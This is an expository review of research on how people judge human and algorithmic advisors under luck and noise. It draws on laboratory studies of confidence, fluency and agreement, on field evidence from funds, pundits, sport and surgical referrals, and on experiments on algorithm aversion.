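In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later measured whether people act on uncertain advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions for money, mostly about basketball, baseball and American football. They then saw an advisor's best guess, for example that two teams would score 45 points in total. At least half also saw an interval around it, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. The interval made participants about 3 percentage points more likely to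 use the advisor's guess instead of their own. The effect was in the same direction in all but one study, although it was too small to be statistically significant in some.

In these studies, giving an interval didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Its effect was similar whether the advice was well calibrated or random, and whether or not participants had seen the advisor's past performance. An interval is still useful to a client who wants to know how uncertain a forecast is.

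Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers, who stop to question a first impression, saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seemed highly certain. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's finding that students were more likely to prefer the overconfident advisor if they scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. However, these may be different traits, and the two studies also used different tasks.

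Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors, including financial advisors, seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Advisors could seem more expert even if they were less confident on average, as long as their confidence varied more. Varied confidence is a better cue than high confidence because a useful forecaster has to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. But an advisor can vary his stated confidence at random, and a client would need to see many results to notice.

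### Calling a 70% forecast wrong

When an advisor gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, many people say the forecast was wrong. A single failure can't show that, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. If a perfectly calibrated advisor makes ten independent forecasts of 70%, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the events won't happen. An advisor who made a hundred such forecasts and saw every event happen would be badly calibrated.

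*Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014) reports seven experiments on how people judge forecasts. In the first, 112 Americans read about a student who predicted a football game between University A and University B, which B won. In one version the student had given A a 70% chance of winning, and in the other he had given B a 30% chance. These are the same forecast, with the same Brier score of 0.49. Yeung asked participants whether the prediction was wrong and how accurate it was.

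Across the experiments, people judged a forecast to be more accurate when it named the outcome that happened. They did so even when it was the worse of two forecasts, and even when they had seen both wordings and agreed that the two meant the same thing. After a crash, an advisor who had warned of a 30% chance of a crash would presumably look better than one who had given a 70% chance of no crash.

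The wording of a probability also affects how much credibility a forecaster loses when an unlikely outcome occurs. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about an erupting volcano. Depending on the version, an expert said it was "unlikely" that the lava would travel 3.5 kilometres, said there was a "20% likelihood" of this, or used both expressions. The lava then travelled further. The expert lost credibility in every version, but least with the number alone and most with the word alone.

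Some loss of credibility was reasonable. If a reader thought the true chance was equally likely to be 20% or 50%, the lava's arrival should make her 71% sure it was 50%. The difference between the two wordings is harder to justify if "unlikely" means about 20%, but many people seem to take it to mean something closer to zero. In earlier experiments that Jenkins and colleagues describe, people asked to complete a sentence about an "unlikely" outcome tended to choose an outcome more extreme than any on record.

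Numbers don't always protect a forecaster's credibility. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found the same advantage for numbers when a low-probability event happened. When it didn't happen, forecasters who had used words were more credible, and for high-probability events the format made no difference. An event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five, so a forecaster who cares only about reputation may usually do better with "unlikely", but would lose more credibility when the event does happen.

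Advisors can also make the same forecast sound stronger or weaker by changing what they estimate. In five studies, Shen and Nero compared forecasts of a team's chance of winning with statistically equivalent forecasts of its winning margin. People thought the favourite was more likely to win when they saw the chance than when they saw the margin.

### Smooth delivery and easy reading

Fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement, can influence them even when an advisor never claims to be sure. Statements are easier to follow when people have heard or read them before, or when they fit what people already know. Such statements are often true, so ease is a reasonable hint of truth. But clear print, a practised voice or a simple story can also make a statement easier to follow, and people seldom ask why it was easy.

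Big Think's *Why Confidence Is Hazardous* reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman similarly regards people's confidence in their own judgments as a feeling that depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. He found that luck explained almost all the differences in success between traders at an investment firm, but neither the traders nor their bosses stopped believing in skill. If Kahneman is right, an advisor with a simple story will probably both feel sure and be easy to follow, so a client who treats these as two separate signs of expertise is counting the story's simplicity twice.

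Shana Carpenter and colleagues tested the effect of delivery in 2013 with a short recorded lecture. Some students watched an instructor who stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. Others watched her give the same explanation haltingly while slumping over her notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about twice as much, but the two groups remembered similar amounts. Later experiments by the same group also found that smooth delivery made students more confident without helping them learn.

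In a well-known 1973 demonstration, an actor introduced as "Dr. Fox" gave audiences of educators and mental health professionals a lively lecture full of contradictions and invented words, and most listeners rated it favourably. No audience heard a dull version for comparison, so the demonstration can't show how much his delivery improved the ratings.

Writers can also seem more intelligent when their text is easy to read. Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that readers thought a writer was less intelligent when the experimenter had replaced simple words in the text with needlessly long ones. The evidence on speech that is hard to understand is less consistent. In 2010 Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported that people were less likely to believe trivia statements from speakers with foreign accents, even when the speakers were only passing on someone else's words. Other researchers later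 looked for this effect and didn't find it.

None of these experiments involved advice that could succeed or fail by luck. They suggest that delivery can shape a first impression, but they don't show how long that impression lasts once a client sees results. A smooth advisor may keep clients longer in a noisy field because he can also explain each loss smoothly. That is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment that varies both delivery and luck.

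### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

A client who never learns the right answers can still compare an advisor's answers with her own. This sounds circular, but it can work. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the advisor is right with probability a and the client with probability c, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

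chance of agreement = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c).

If the client is right 71% of the time, an advisor who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62.6% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54.2%. Over many questions, she can identify the better advisor by how often each agrees with her, without seeing any results.

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested whether people choose advisors this way. They ran nine online experiments with 360 participants in total. In some, participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots; in others, they dated twentieth-century events. They answered each question, saw advice from a computer-generated advisor and could then change their answer. After getting to know two advisors separately, they chose which one to consult on each further question.

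The experiments made three comparisons. The first two varied mainly how accurate the advisors were or how often they agreed with the participant. The last set an accurate advisor against one whose advice mostly followed the participant's own answer. This table shows how often participants chose the first advisor named in each row:

| Choice of advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
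|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Without feedback, participants in both tasks preferred the advisor who agreed with them more often. They preferred the more accurate advisor only in the dots task, where they saw 60 answers from each advisor, compared with 15 in the dates task. The 45% result in the dates task could easily be chance. Participants in that task were right only 59% of the time on their own, so the more accurate advisor agreed with them only about 4 percentage points more often than the less accurate one did.

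Feedback made a large difference when participants had to choose between accuracy and agreement. With feedback, they picked the accurate advisor 83% of the time, the strongest preference in any of the experiments. In the dating experiments that made this comparison, the accurate advisor's advice also reduced participants' average error far more, by 9.7 years compared with 1.5 years for the agreeing advisor's. It is less clear that feedback removes a preference for agreement when the advisors are about equally accurate, because the drop in how often participants picked the agreeing advisor, from 63% to 52%, wasn't statistically significant.

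Jaquiery and Yeung expected that, without feedback, participants would prefer the agreeing advisor to the accurate one, as they should if people judge accuracy only by agreement. On average, participants had no preference, but individuals varied widely, and some chose the same advisor every time. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some participants may have become suspicious of an advisor who agreed with them even when they were very unsure. Agreement therefore seems to be one cue among several.

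### When agreement misleads

In noisy fields, agreement is a very weak sign of an advisor's skill. If a client is right about 55% of market moves, she will agree 51% of the time with an advisor who is right about 60% of them, and 50% of the time with one who guesses. She could tell these advisors apart by checking about 150 of their answers against the results, but the same statistical test would need about 15,000 answers if she checked them against her own. If she is no better than a guesser, she will agree with both advisors equally often, and if she is wrong more often than right, she will agree less with the better one.

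Agreement also misleads a client when the advisor's errors aren't independent of her own. If the two read the same newspapers or share the same hopes about a stock, they will often agree even if both are usually wrong. An advisor who wants to keep a client can also find out what she thinks and repeat it. If he always does this, his advice will be exactly as accurate as her own opinions and add nothing to what she knew.

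Feedback would help less in a market than it did in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments. Their participants learned the true date of each event, and the accurate advisor was typically about 4 years off while the agreeing one was about 16 years off. Market results would often count against the better advisor. If one advisor is right 60% of the time and a flatterer is right 50% of the time, the flatterer would do at least as well over 15 predictions each about a third of the time.

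Suppose a client with no view of her own hears two advisors each give an event a 70% chance. She should put the chance at about 84% if they reached their forecasts from separate evidence, but at 70% if one copied the other. Strueder and Windschitl note that people in past research often paid little attention to this difference when combining numerical forecasts. They also describe a 2022 study by Mislavsky and Gaertig, in which people were more likely to give a more extreme forecast than either advisor when the advisors used words such as "rather likely" than when they used numbers.

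## Field evidence from funds, pundits, tipsters and sport

Most people in these experiments judged invented advisors for a short time, with little money at stake. Real clients have more to lose and longer to learn, so they might do better. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, report new experiments in which people again gave too much credit to skill or effort and too little to chance, but experiments like these can't show whether a pension fund or a football club would make the same mistake. To find out, researchers need records of what investors, employers and doctors actually did. But they rarely know how skilled the advisor was or what the client knew, so a choice that looks like a mistake may have had a good reason.

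### Investors who chase returns

Erik Sirri and Peter Tufano reported in 1998 that investors in American stock mutual funds put disproportionately large sums into the funds that had just performed best, but didn't leave the worst funds at a similar rate. Their data covered two decades. In 2022 Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues found that investors mostly followed recent returns and the star ratings that the research firm Morningstar calculates from past returns.

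Whether this is a mistake depends on how well past returns measure skill. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* describes a study by the economist Bradford Cornell of 1,034 funds with the same investment style. Cornell estimated that about 92% of the variation in their performance was noise. If so, an investor should expect a fund that beat its peers by 10 percentage points this year to beat them by only 8% of that, or 0.8 points, next year.

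Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested whether funds' long-run records were more extreme than luck alone would produce. They estimated the alphas of 3,156 American share funds between January 1984 and September 2006, and subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns. This created imaginary funds with the same ups and downs as the real ones but a true alpha of zero. They then drew 273 months at random from the period, allowing repeats, and calculated each imaginary fund's t-statistic. After doing this 10,000 times, they could compare the real funds' t-statistics with those that luck would produce:

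| Position among funds | Luck alone | Real funds before expenses | Real funds after expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.19 | −2.84 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.47 |

Before expenses, the best funds did better, and the worst did worse, than luck would explain, so managers seem to differ in skill. After expenses, an alpha of zero means that a manager has just enough skill to cover the fund's costs. Even the fund at the 95th percentile had a slightly weaker record than luck would have produced if every manager had exactly that much skill.

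Fama and French estimate that true alphas before expenses have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. The average fund's expenses were about 1.3 points a year. If true alphas are normally distributed around zero, only about 15% of managers had enough skill to cover those expenses, and a client might need decades of returns to recognise one of them.

The test may have missed some skill, as Harvey and Liu argue in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2022). A fund that existed for only part of the period may appear in very few of the randomly drawn months, so its t-statistic can be extreme by chance. The test then overstates the role of luck. Harvey and Liu also found that an earlier method, which had suggested more skill, often detected skill where none existed.

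Experimenters can choose how skilled the advisors in a study are, but only field data can show how skilled real clients' advisors are.

### Berk and Green's defence of chasing returns

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors can rationally chase returns even if good performance doesn't last. In their model, some managers have lasting skill, but a fund's costs rise faster than its size, for example because large trades move prices against the fund.

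Suppose investors think that a manager can beat the market by 3% a year before costs. She charges 1% and loses another 0.5 percentage points for each $1 billion she manages. Investors will add money until the fund reaches $4 billion, when they no longer expect it to beat the market after costs. If a good year then persuades them that she can beat the market by 3.5% before costs, they will add another $1 billion, and the expected advantage after costs will fall back to zero. The new money has followed her good year and her outperformance has disappeared, but nobody has made a mistake. She benefits from her skill through her yearly fees, which rise from $40 million to $50 million.

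Under Berk and Green's model, a fund's failure to repeat its success doesn't prove that the success was luck. But Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns. The model implies that investors should expect to match the market after costs, but Fama and French found that the money in active funds trailed comparable passive investments by 0.8 to 1 percentage points a year. They also object that active investors as a group can't beat the market before costs, since one active investor's gain is another's loss. Mutual funds could still beat it at the expense of other active investors, but Fama and French found little sign of this.

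Berk and Jules van Binsbergen offered evidence on the other side in 2015. They measured skill in dollars, multiplying a fund's advantage before fees by its size, so a manager with a small advantage on a huge fund could count as highly skilled. By this measure the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences in skill between managers lasted for up to ten years. Investors also gave more money to managers who later added more.

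These findings are compatible if investors move money toward the better managers but keep too much in active funds overall. Chasing returns would then be less foolish than it looks, although the average investor would still do better in a cheap index fund.

### Pension funds that hire recent winners

Professionals choose the investment managers for pension funds and endowments, and many pay consultants to help them. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) covers the choices of about 3,400 of these organisations, known as plan sponsors, between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors typically hired firms that had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but the firms didn't keep beating them after they were hired.

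According to LeCompte's summary of a 2006 draft that covered 8,204 hirings and 910 firings, managers of American shares beat their benchmarks by 12.0% before they were hired and by 0.7% afterwards. AZ Big Media gives a slightly different average of 13.8% for the three years before hiring, and says that returns afterwards were close to or below the benchmark. It quotes Wahal as saying that the hired managers didn't do poorly, just less well than before.

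Luck could explain most of this drop. If Cornell's estimate for mutual funds also applied to these managers, a sponsor should expect only about a fifth of a three-year lead to continue. A manager who was 12% ahead over three years would then be expected to lead by about 2.5% over the next three. Some of the rest could arise because newly hired managers have more money to invest, which lowers returns in Berk and Green's model.

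Firing managers didn't help either. After managers were fired, their returns were usually no different from their benchmarks and sometimes better. Goyal and Wahal found that sponsors who replaced one manager with another would have earned about the same by keeping the old one. Swedroe lists this study among those in which fired managers outperformed their replacements, but according to its abstract, their returns were no different. Even with equal returns, sponsors gained nothing to cover the cost of switching. Swedroe also cites a study by Tim Jenkinson, Howard Jones and Jose Vicente Martinez that found no evidence that consultants' recommendations improved sponsors' returns.

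The sponsors look worse in more recent data. Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, studied how sponsors allocated $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. The firms the sponsors chose later earned significantly lower returns than the available firms they passed over. Chasing past returns should do no harm on average if those returns are pure noise, and in Berk and Green's model all the firms should have similar prospects. The sponsors may therefore have given too much money to recent winners.

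In the published version of the study, Goyal and colleagues found that a personal connection between the sponsor and the firm affected hiring about as much as past performance did, but didn't lead to better returns. An experimenter who shows participants only a track record would miss this effect. Sponsors may also prefer recent winners because hiring one is easier to defend to a board if the manager later does badly. Goyal and Wahal note that sponsors fired managers for various reasons, so not every firing was a judgment about skill.

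### Pundits and market gurus

In the best-known study of pundits, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he analysed more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. Many questions had three possible answers, such as "increase", "decrease" or "stay about the same". The average expert did roughly as well as someone guessing at random, and simple statistical rules did better. Experts who interpreted everything through one big idea were the least accurate. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more readily did slightly better than guessing.

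Tetlock also found that better-known experts tended to be less accurate. He suggested that experts with one big idea tell simple, confident stories, which the media like. This fits the experiments on confidence and fluency, but there are other possible explanations, such as that fame may make experts overconfident. The finding doesn't show that audiences prefer inaccurate experts, because journalists and producers decide which experts audiences hear.

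Market commentators don't seem to do any better. CXO Advisory's *Getting Expert Advice (Delegating Strategy Development)* describes about 6,500 public forecasts of the American stock market that 68 experts made between 2005 and 2012. About 47% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This doesn't prove the experts were worse than guessers, because they were all forecasting the same market and shared much of their luck.

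Individual experts' hit rates ranged from about 30% to about 70%. If all 68 experts had the same 47% chance of being right and each made 96 independent forecasts, luck alone would typically produce hit rates from about 35% to 59%. The wider range may reflect real differences in skill, but some experts had made few forecasts, and each expert's forecasts were probably related. Even the 70% record might therefore have been due to luck.

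Some of the experts objected to their grades. One told CXO Advisory, "I will be right eventually; I just don't know when." Another blamed an unlikely event and said it was just bad luck.

The same excuse was more plausible for some forecasters than for others after the 2016 American presidential election. Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* reports that the forecaster Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning, while other forecasts went as high as 99%. When Clinton lost, critics accused the forecasters of ignorance or bias. But the 99% forecast did much worse than Silver's, with a Brier score of 0.98 compared with 0.51.

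Jadrian Wooten and Ben Smith studied whether sports pundits gain more followers by being confident or by being right. They analysed Twitter predictions about the 2012 baseball playoffs and the 2013 Super Bowl, and measured confidence by the strength of the language. They estimated that confidence would increase a professional pundit's following by about 17%, and predicting every game correctly by about 3%. Confident pundits may also have been funnier or posted more, and many fans follow pundits for entertainment. Fans also had little reason to reward accuracy over a few weeks of games.

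### Football tipsters

Newspaper tipsters are easier to grade than political pundits because they make many definite predictions about matches that end within days. David Forrest and Robert Simmons reported in 2000 that tipsters in British newspapers predicted football results better than random guessing would. However, the tipsters made poor use of publicly available information, and following their consensus worked better than following a single tipster.

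In 2009 Martin Spann and Bernd Skiera compared tipsters with betting odds and a prediction market over three seasons of the top German league. The odds and the prediction market were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the tipsters. Even the better forecasts didn't produce a reliable profit, because the state bookmaker kept about 25% of the money staked.

A tipster can therefore beat random guessing and still be useless to a bettor. For example, a tipster who mostly picks the stronger team will be right fairly often, but the odds already reflect which team is stronger. Bettors who judge a tipster by hit rate alone will miss this. These studies measured only the tipsters' accuracy, not how many readers bet on their tips, so they can't show that readers trusted the tipsters too much.

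### Investment influencers

Social media lets researchers compare advisors' results with the size of their audiences. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 users of StockTwits, a site where people share investment ideas. The paper calls these users financial influencers, though the typical one had only ten followers.

They measured how each share that a user had praised or criticised performed over the next 20 trading days, after allowing for common factors that affect share prices. A fall after a negative post counted in the user's favour. Since these results were very noisy, Kakhbod and colleagues didn't take them at face value. They treated each user's measured alpha as true alpha plus luck, and estimated which mix of true alphas would best explain all the results together:

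| Type of influencer | Share of users | Average monthly alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | Up to 2.6% |
| Unskilled | 17% | 0 |
| "Antiskilled" | 55% | −2.3% |

The skilled users had fewer followers than the other two groups. They also posted less and tended to go against recent price movements and the general mood. The antiskilled users chased rising prices and were usually too optimistic. Followers could have used these habits as clues to skill, but they seem to have ignored them or preferred other qualities.

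The split between the three groups is less certain than it appears in the table. The users' t-statistics ranged from −8,637 to 4,328, so the standard errors must be far too small for at least some users. One possible reason is that several posts about the same share in the same month depend on much the same luck, like the ten calls in the earlier example that all depended on one interest-rate cut. If the analysis counts such posts as separate evidence, it will classify too many lucky users as skilled and too many unlucky ones as antiskilled. Kakhbod and colleagues report that skill persisted, but they checked this by comparing the first year with the whole period, which includes the first year.

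Popularity may also have little to do with trust. Frequent posting attracts followers, and some people may follow an influencer for amusement without trading on the advice. The site also doesn't vet its influencers. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Seeking Alpha by Chukwuma Dim, which found that 56% of authors on that site, which has editorial standards, correctly predicted returns.

### Shots that hit the post

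In all these cases, researchers had to estimate how much of an advisor's record was luck. In sport, they can sometimes find events that differ only by luck. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared football shots that hit the frame of the goal and bounced in with shots from similar positions that hit the frame and bounced out. Players can hardly aim precisely enough to control the bounce, so the comparison is close to a randomized experiment.

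The researchers say in The Conversation that they collected more than 13,000 such shots. The University of Technology Sydney (2019) reports that players whose shots went in got significantly more playing time in the next match than those whose shots stayed out. Journalists and fans also rated the scorers more highly, although the scorers and the players who missed didn't differ significantly in average performance.

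A lucky goal helped a player more when it was critical to the match and when he was still establishing himself. Coaches know less about newcomers, so real evidence of skill should affect their opinions more. But a lucky bounce isn't evidence of any player's skill, so it shouldn't have changed coaches' opinions.

This result shows that professionals make the same mistake as students in a laboratory, even though coaches watch the players closely and can lose their jobs for choosing badly. The extra playing time still has other possible explanations. A goal may make a player more confident, or a coach may reward scorers to encourage the others. A goal also makes a win more likely, and coaches may prefer not to change a winning team. Journalists may have been rating a player's contribution to the result rather than how well he played.

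### Narrow losses and dismissed coaches

Basketball coaches seem reluctant to change a winning team. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) first studied American football coaches, then used data from over 20,000 NBA basketball games. According to *The Blame Game* in Behavioral Scientist, which draws on research one of them co-wrote, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

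Teams that lost by one point had nearly the same records over the five games before and the five games after as teams that won by one point, so the result of such a close game is almost no evidence of which team is better. The published version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* adds that coaches made more changes after a loss even when they should have expected to lose.

Free throws offer another test, because a team can't interfere with an opponent's free throw. If opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the starting players in the next game. This effect is small, but it should be zero. Coaches might have some control by having their players foul the worst shooters, but if some coaches were good at this, their opponents' success rates would be consistent over time, and they weren't. Betting markets couldn't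 predict opponents' free-throw success either.

Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern in the NBA, women's professional basketball, college basketball and the NFL. The published version reports that the bias has weakened over time in some cases, so some coaches may be learning.

Coaches may have reasons for these changes other than misjudging their players. After a loss, fans and owners may expect them to respond, and a new line-up is an easy way to show that they have. Coaches may also want to test ideas and prefer to wait for a loss to justify it. Neither reason would make a narrow loss better evidence about the team than a narrow win.

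Coaches also lose their own jobs through bad luck. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied coaches in the top leagues of England, Spain, Italy, France and Germany from 2016/17 to 2020/21. They measured luck by how many key players opponents were missing through injury, which makes a match easier but is outside the coach's control. Clubs were more likely to dismiss unlucky coaches, particularly when the team was doing worse than its pre-season target or was at risk of relegation. Bad luck raised the chance of dismissal more than good luck lowered it.

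Jedelhauser and colleagues think that pressure makes it harder for a club's board to process information carefully, but they accept that a board under pressure may also want to satisfy angry fans. A board might even know that the coach was unlucky and dismiss him anyway, because relegation is so expensive that any change seems worth trying. Experiments that ask only for ratings would miss such motives, but field data can't easily separate them from misjudgment.

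### Surgeons after a patient's death

Doctors who refer patients to surgeons choose an expert on someone else's behalf, and they usually find out how the operation went. In *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, Sarsons (2017) used these referrals to study how doctors judge surgeons. She used a 20% sample of claims from 2008 to 2012 under Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme, mainly for older people. She matched male and female surgeons with similar experience and referral histories who performed the same procedure on similar patients.

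Sarsons counted an outcome as bad if the patient died within seven days. She counted it as unexpectedly good if the case was among the riskiest 1% and the patient survived without returning to hospital within 30 days. This table shows how the number of patients that the doctor sent to the surgeon each quarter then changed, after allowing for trends over time:

| Outcome | Male surgeon | Female surgeon |
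|---|---|---|
| Patient died | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Unexpectedly good result | +0.60 | +0.35 |

Before a patient died, male and female surgeons both received about 0.65 patients a quarter from the referring doctor. After the death, women's referrals fell by about a third, while men's still rose slightly. Sarsons compared these surgeons with similar ones whose patients had survived, and estimated that men received about 0.22 fewer referrals a quarter than they would have without the death, and women about 0.6 fewer.

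Some reaction to a death is reasonable. Fewer than 1% of these surgeons' patients died within a week, so one death is much stronger evidence about a surgeon's skill than one survival. If good surgeons lose 0.8% of comparable patients and bad ones lose 1.6%, one death doubles the odds that a surgeon is bad, and it would take about 86 survivals to bring the odds back down.

It is harder to justify treating men and women differently. Sarsons found that a death didn't predict future deaths any better for women than for men. Hidden differences in patients' health could explain the gap only if they were implausibly large. After a woman's patient died, doctors also became less likely to start referring patients to other women in her specialty, but a man's bad result didn't affect referrals to other men. This makes it unlikely that the drop in referrals came only from female surgeons turning patients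 away. Patients' own preferences might still explain part of the drop, since Sarsons couldn't observe every choice directly.

Doctors seem to have blamed female surgeons' bad results on their ability and male surgeons' on chance. The gap shrank as a doctor gained experience with a surgeon, and it disappeared after about 22 successful referrals to a woman in the year before the patient's death. An experiment with a single rating couldn't have shown this gradual correction. The correction comes too late for a surgeon the doctor has already stopped referring patients to.

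Later studies support the more general finding that doctors react to their own patients' outcomes. Haye (2024), in *Effect of patient death on referrals to cardiac specialists*, compared pairs of doctors and heart surgeons who had just had a patient die with pairs who would have one die five quarters later. Referrals fell significantly after the death.

McCarthy and Richards-Shubik (2026), in *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, studied 4.5 million joint replacements and found that doctors adjusted their referrals specifically to their own patients' outcomes. Each doctor sees only a small part of a surgeon's record, so luck may lead doctors to different opinions of the same surgeon. McCarthy and Richards-Shubik estimate that with full information about quality, doctors would send about a quarter of patients to a different specialist. Patients' outcomes would improve by a small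 but meaningful amount, even after allowing for doctors' habits and specialists' limited capacity.

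## Experiments in which the advisor is an AI

Luck makes it hard to judge an AI advisor, just as it does a human one, but people may also expect different things of a machine. In experiments from the 2010s, people often stopped using a statistical formula after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative. In recent experiments with chatbots, people have more often kept following bad advice.

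### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the name in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested the idea in five experiments with nearly 2,400 people.

In three of the experiments, participants read real applications to a business school and predicted how each student later ranked in the class. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Most participants first saw 10 or 15 practice rounds, which showed the true answers next to the model's predictions, a person's predictions or both. Everyone then chose whether the model or the person would determine their bonus in the rounds that counted. The person was usually the participant,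 but in one experiment it was someone else.

The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about the students and nearly twice as large in predictions about the airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's practice results were less likely to choose it than participants who hadn't. The 741 people who saw both sets of practice results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it outperform the person.

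Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, especially for anyone who had expected it to be nearly perfect, because its predictions for the students were off by about 23 percentiles on average. But the human predictions were off by more, and participants were much more forgiving of those errors. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the person's errors clearly lowered confidence in the person in only one. Most participants who were equally confident in both still chose the person.

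One explanation is that people expect machines not to make mistakes. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls this expectation the "perfect automation schema", under which any error suggests that the whole system is faulty. *Human judgment*, a chapter on forecasting, points out that noise makes errors inevitable for both humans and algorithms. An overseer who takes the first mistake as a sign of a broken system will therefore soon lose most good AI advisors, as happens with skilled human advisors when clients drop them after a single miss.

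According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" only when the algorithm is recognisably the better choice, while others use it for any basic dislike of algorithms. Only the first kind is clearly a mistake. An overseer who has only a short, noisy record to go on often can't tell which advisor is better, and in that case preferring the human may not make her decisions any worse on average.

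The aversion isn't universal either. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's, and Boorman's volunteers gave people and algorithms similar credit overall. In the 2015 experiments, participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, so some of the aversion may be people's attachment to their own judgment. This would also help explain why, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people used an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts.

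### Why noisy fields favour human judgment

Algorithm aversion seems to be worse where outcomes are harder to predict. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm in less predictable fields. Dietvorst and Bharti attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, according to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

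People who feel this way will take risks for a chance of a perfect forecast. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, describes the preference with a penalty equal to the error raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half, the square root, makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose a client expects an algorithm to be steady and a human forecaster to be erratic:

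| Field | Forecaster | Errors the client expects | Average error | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Algorithm | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictable | Human | 0 or 9, equally often | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Noisy | Algorithm | Always 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Noisy | Human | 0 or 25, equally often | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The human's average error is 3.5 larger than the algorithm's in both fields. The client prefers the algorithm in the predictable field but the human in the noisy one, because there the algorithm is always noticeably wrong and the human seems to have an even chance of being exactly right.

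The client's mistake in this example is probably her belief that the human will be exactly right half the time, since noise makes perfect forecasts rarer for everyone. Dietvorst and Bharti's participants seem to have held a milder version of this belief. Chicago Booth reports that they chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought theirs were more likely to be perfect.

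The 2015 experiments fit this explanation less well. Dietvorst and colleagues considered at the time whether people choose human forecasters for a better chance of a perfect forecast, but participants' stated beliefs didn't support the idea. In the later studies, which tested the preference more directly, participants chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one with the better chance of a perfect or near-perfect forecast, and would pay more for it. So the preference seems real, but it may not have driven the choices in 2015.

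Dietvorst's more recent work, with 16 studies, shows the same preference in people's own predictions. In one study, participants learned how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had. The average was 3.2 out of 5, but the most common number was 5. When asked to predict the number for the next flower, 68% answered within half a petal of 5. In two similar studies, participants who were better with numbers were more likely to predict the most common outcome, so confusion probably doesn't explain the preference.

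*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* provides some evidence against diminishing sensitivity. Its representative survey found no sign of it in how many errors people would accept from algorithms in areas such as credit scoring. But a loan decision is either right or wrong, so this is a different question from how people judge forecasts, which can be slightly or badly off.

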